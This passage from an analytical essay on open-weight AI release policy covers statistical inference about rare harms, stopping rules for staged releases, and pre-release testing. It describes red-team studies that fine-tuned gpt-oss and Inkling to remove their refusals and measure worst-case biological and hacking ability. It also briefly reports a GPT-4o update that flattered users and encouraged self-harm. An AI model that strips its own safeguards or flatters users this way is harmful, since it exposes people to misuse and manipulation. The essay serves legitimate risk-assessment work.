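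For rare harms, it helps to record attempts as well as successes. Suppose one in fifty serious attempts at a biological attack succeeds, so that 0.02 successes a year imply one attempt a year, and suppose investigators discover half of the attempts. With the same two-year lag, the chance of seeing no successful attack in five years would be 0.94, and the chance of seeing no attempt would be 0.21. The one-in-fifty success rate is a guess, and a different rate would change the 0.21. The analyst also has to define a serious attempt beforehand, or a curious student's question may be counted as one.

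The plan should also state what finding would stop the next stage of a release. Suppose a dangerous model would lead to an average of three visible cases during a stage, and a harmless one to an average of 0.2 because investigators sometimes blame a model wrongly. The number of cases the developer requires before stopping then determines how often it would halt a harmless model or continue releasing a dangerous one.

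| Stop if investigators confirm | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| One case or more | 95% | 18% |
| Two or more | 80% | 2% |
| Three or more | 58% | 0.1% |

A developer that would deeply regret publishing a dangerous model should choose the first rule and accept some false alarms. If it chooses after seeing the cases, it will be tempted to pick whichever rule allows the release.

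When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it did not say in advance how many cases of misuse, or what kind, would make it withhold the full model. It therefore had to judge after the fact whether the plans for misuse it saw on forums were serious.

Many developers of open-weight models don't report staging their releases. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of 16 popular models, ten for language and six for generating images or video, and found no mention of staged deployment as a safety measure. Some developers may have staged a release without documenting it, but outsiders can't check an unpublished stopping rule.

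### Predictions already on record

In October 2026, the Belfer Center published nine predictions about what a future AI disaster would look like. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote them, told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that a major attack is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use the same thresholds. Casper expects the main dangers to be biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The model involved will probably be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards.

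A numerical definition prevents the kind of dispute that followed Lambert's "fine" and Wiblin's "disaster". But these predictions are about how the first major attack will happen, so only an attack can test them. They don't include an expected rate of attacks, and without one nobody can say how surprising a quiet year is.

The prediction about the model also needs a definition of poor safeguards that doesn't depend on the outcome. Once terrorists have used a hosted model to kill people, almost everyone will say its safeguards were poor. A list of adequate safeguards, written beforehand, would make it possible to show that the prediction was wrong.

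*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead predicts that extremists will take up AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Propaganda and recruitment would be among the most important uses. On this view, terrorists could rely on AI more every year while the number of major attacks stayed at zero. Researchers couldn't tell gradual adoption from no adoption by counting major attacks alone, so they would also have to track smaller uses.

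Such uses can stay hidden for a long time. Juelich, another Belfer author, interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. They said they had begun using AI years earlier, and Juelich reports that it has become part of the group's combat and daily operations. The interviews don't show how many deaths AI added, if any, but they are evidence that counting only major AI-enabled attacks can miss years of use by a very violent group.

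Forecasts with figures and dates are easier to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predict that cybercrime losses by 2031 would be about 52 percent higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. Even this forecast will be hard to check, because only one of the two scenarios will happen. Losses reported to the FBI have grown by about 27 percent a year since ChatGPT's release. At that pace, they would rise by 52 percent in less than two years, whatever the cause.

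A monitoring plan also covers only the harms that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It proposes that analysts systematically write and refine catastrophe scenarios to get a fuller list of events to assign probabilities to. With such an exercise, the American officials who feared that published encryption would help Soviet spies might have thought of criminals too.

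### Staged access and government monitoring

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, proposes a more cautious route to publishing a model's weights. A release can begin with a limited group who use the model on the company's servers, then widen to the public under monitoring, and eventually reach open weights. Before that last stage, users could fine-tune the model on their own data through a hosted service such as Thinking Machines' Tinker, while the company could still monitor them and revoke their access. At each step the developer would choose "the most open option the evidence supports", which might mean never publishing the weights.

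This improves on GPT-2's staged release because the early stages take place on servers with logs. But Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify the next stage, what should pause the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish stop conditions later.

The company also wants the stages to move quickly, so that what defenders learn is still relevant when they need it. Short stages make silence much less informative. With the spam inputs from the table, a three-month stage would have a 59 percent chance of passing quietly even if the model were dangerous. That assumes as many users as in a full release, and with fewer users silence would be even more likely. A short stage may still be worthwhile, because three months can be long enough for defenders to find and patch software flaws.

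Guardrails also make silence during the hosted stages harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using a fine-tuning service as a trial stage would typically not restrict the training data, to observe more realistic misuse. This would make silence more meaningful, but it would also expose other people to some of the harm the trial is supposed to prevent. Goldstein and Sastry raised this ethical problem about learning from observed use.

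In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), recommended that the government monitor the risks of powerful open-weight models and not restrict the models for the time being. It also considered accepting or promoting their openness. NTIA wanted the government to be able to respond quickly to risks, which could include limiting access to particular models.

NTIA admitted that its report gave "relatively little insight" into future models. It also said, in a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), that measuring marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult even if people could perfectly predict models' capabilities. These limits were good reasons to collect evidence, but they also meant the recommendation might not suit the next generation of models.

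The government has since built some of the capacity that NTIA asked for. CAISI, also part of the Commerce Department, has tested several Chinese open-weight models. Responding is harder than monitoring, because if American officials find that a model people have already downloaded is dangerous, they can do little more than warn the public and press companies to patch their software faster.

### Testing instead of waiting

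Testing can provide evidence before a release, and for rare harms it can be much more informative than a quiet period afterward. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of the models that would greatly help people carry out a biological attack and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. Someone who thought a model was 50 percent likely to be dangerous would lower that to 18 percent if it passed. With the biological inputs from the table, it would take about 77 quiet years to lower the estimate that far by waiting.

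OpenAI published a test of this kind in August 2025, when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what a determined attacker could turn the model into. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a similar model from scratch.

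The team first rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests, which cut its refusals almost to zero while preserving its general ability. To make it as capable as possible in biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles. They then compared its results with those of other open-weight models and o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

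In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 model with a browser. The hacking version improved very little. In simulated attacks on networks, every model tested, including o3, failed every time unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models but would not substantially advance them. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

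The comparison was unfair to gpt-oss in one respect, because the team underestimated the rival open models by not giving them the same harmful training. Other limits make the result less reassuring. The team used a fairly small set of training data and basic tools, and an attacker might get further by adding back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out.

The hacking result also quickly became a poor guide to later models. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon, which developers try to fix in every new model. Within a year, Kimi K3 had completed a 32-step simulated attack, though in a different test.

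Critics of the study accepted that gpt-oss was not much more dangerous than other open models, but pointed out that this doesn't show how dangerous any of them are. Wallace and colleagues also warn that small increases can add up over a series of releases, and say developers should consider absolute risk as well. Their comparison with o3 partly addresses absolute risk, because OpenAI had rated o3 against a fixed threshold. But the comparison is only as reliable as that rating, and some critics doubted that the tests could rule out a "High" level of biological risk for either model.

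Thinking Machines took a similar approach with its open-weight model Inkling. It removed the model's refusals, ran its own tests and had four outside organizations run others. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company accepts that staying behind the frontier is not enough, so it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. But its main conclusion is still a comparison with existing models, so it has the same weakness.

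Estimating absolute risk requires a figure for λ, which a test score doesn't provide by itself. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out a way to get from a test score to that figure, using past cases, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events. In one of its scenarios, AI enables an extra 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The resulting estimate depends on uncertain guesses about how many such people would want to try, but the paper states those guesses explicitly, so other people can challenge them.

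Testing can also leave the risk uncertain. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that, even after extensive evaluations, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can keep studying its hosted model, but the developer of an open-weight model has to decide before release whether to accept that uncertainty permanently.

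### Irreversible releases and the cost of delay

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, because users can keep running the copies they have downloaded. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading the larger version more than 3 million times a month.

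That is a strong reason to be cautious about publishing weights, but delay has drawbacks too. Thinking Machines points out that by studying open weights directly, researchers learned how easily people can remove a model's refusals. Defenders also need models they can adapt. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Hosted fine-tuning can provide much of this benefit while the developer waits, though researchers who need to examine the weights would still need special access.

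A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose there is a probability p that publishing the weights would cause a loss L, and a probability r that waiting would reveal the danger in time to prevent it. Waiting then saves an average of

p × r × L

and is worthwhile if that exceeds the cost of the delay. Let p be 10 percent and L be 100, in whatever units people use to compare harms and benefits. A year spent only watching for a biological attack has about a 0.4 percent chance of revealing the danger, going by the earlier table, so it saves 0.04. If the developer spends the time on a test that would catch the danger 80 percent of the time, the delay saves 8.

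Someone who puts the harm from delay at 2 should therefore wait for the test, while someone who puts it at 10 should publish now. They can agree about the evidence and still disagree about the release, because one gives more weight to what defenders and researchers lose during the delay. Neither should wait just to see whether a quiet year follows.

Delay can also reduce the loss itself if defenders use the time to repair software. A few months of restricted access may be worthwhile for a model that is good at hacking, even if nobody learns anything new about how dangerous it is. The benefit is smaller if a competitor is about to publish the weights of a similar model, since attackers will soon have what they need anyway. But if every developer expects the others to publish, each can decide that its own delay would achieve little, and all may release models they would have held back if the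 others had agreed to wait.
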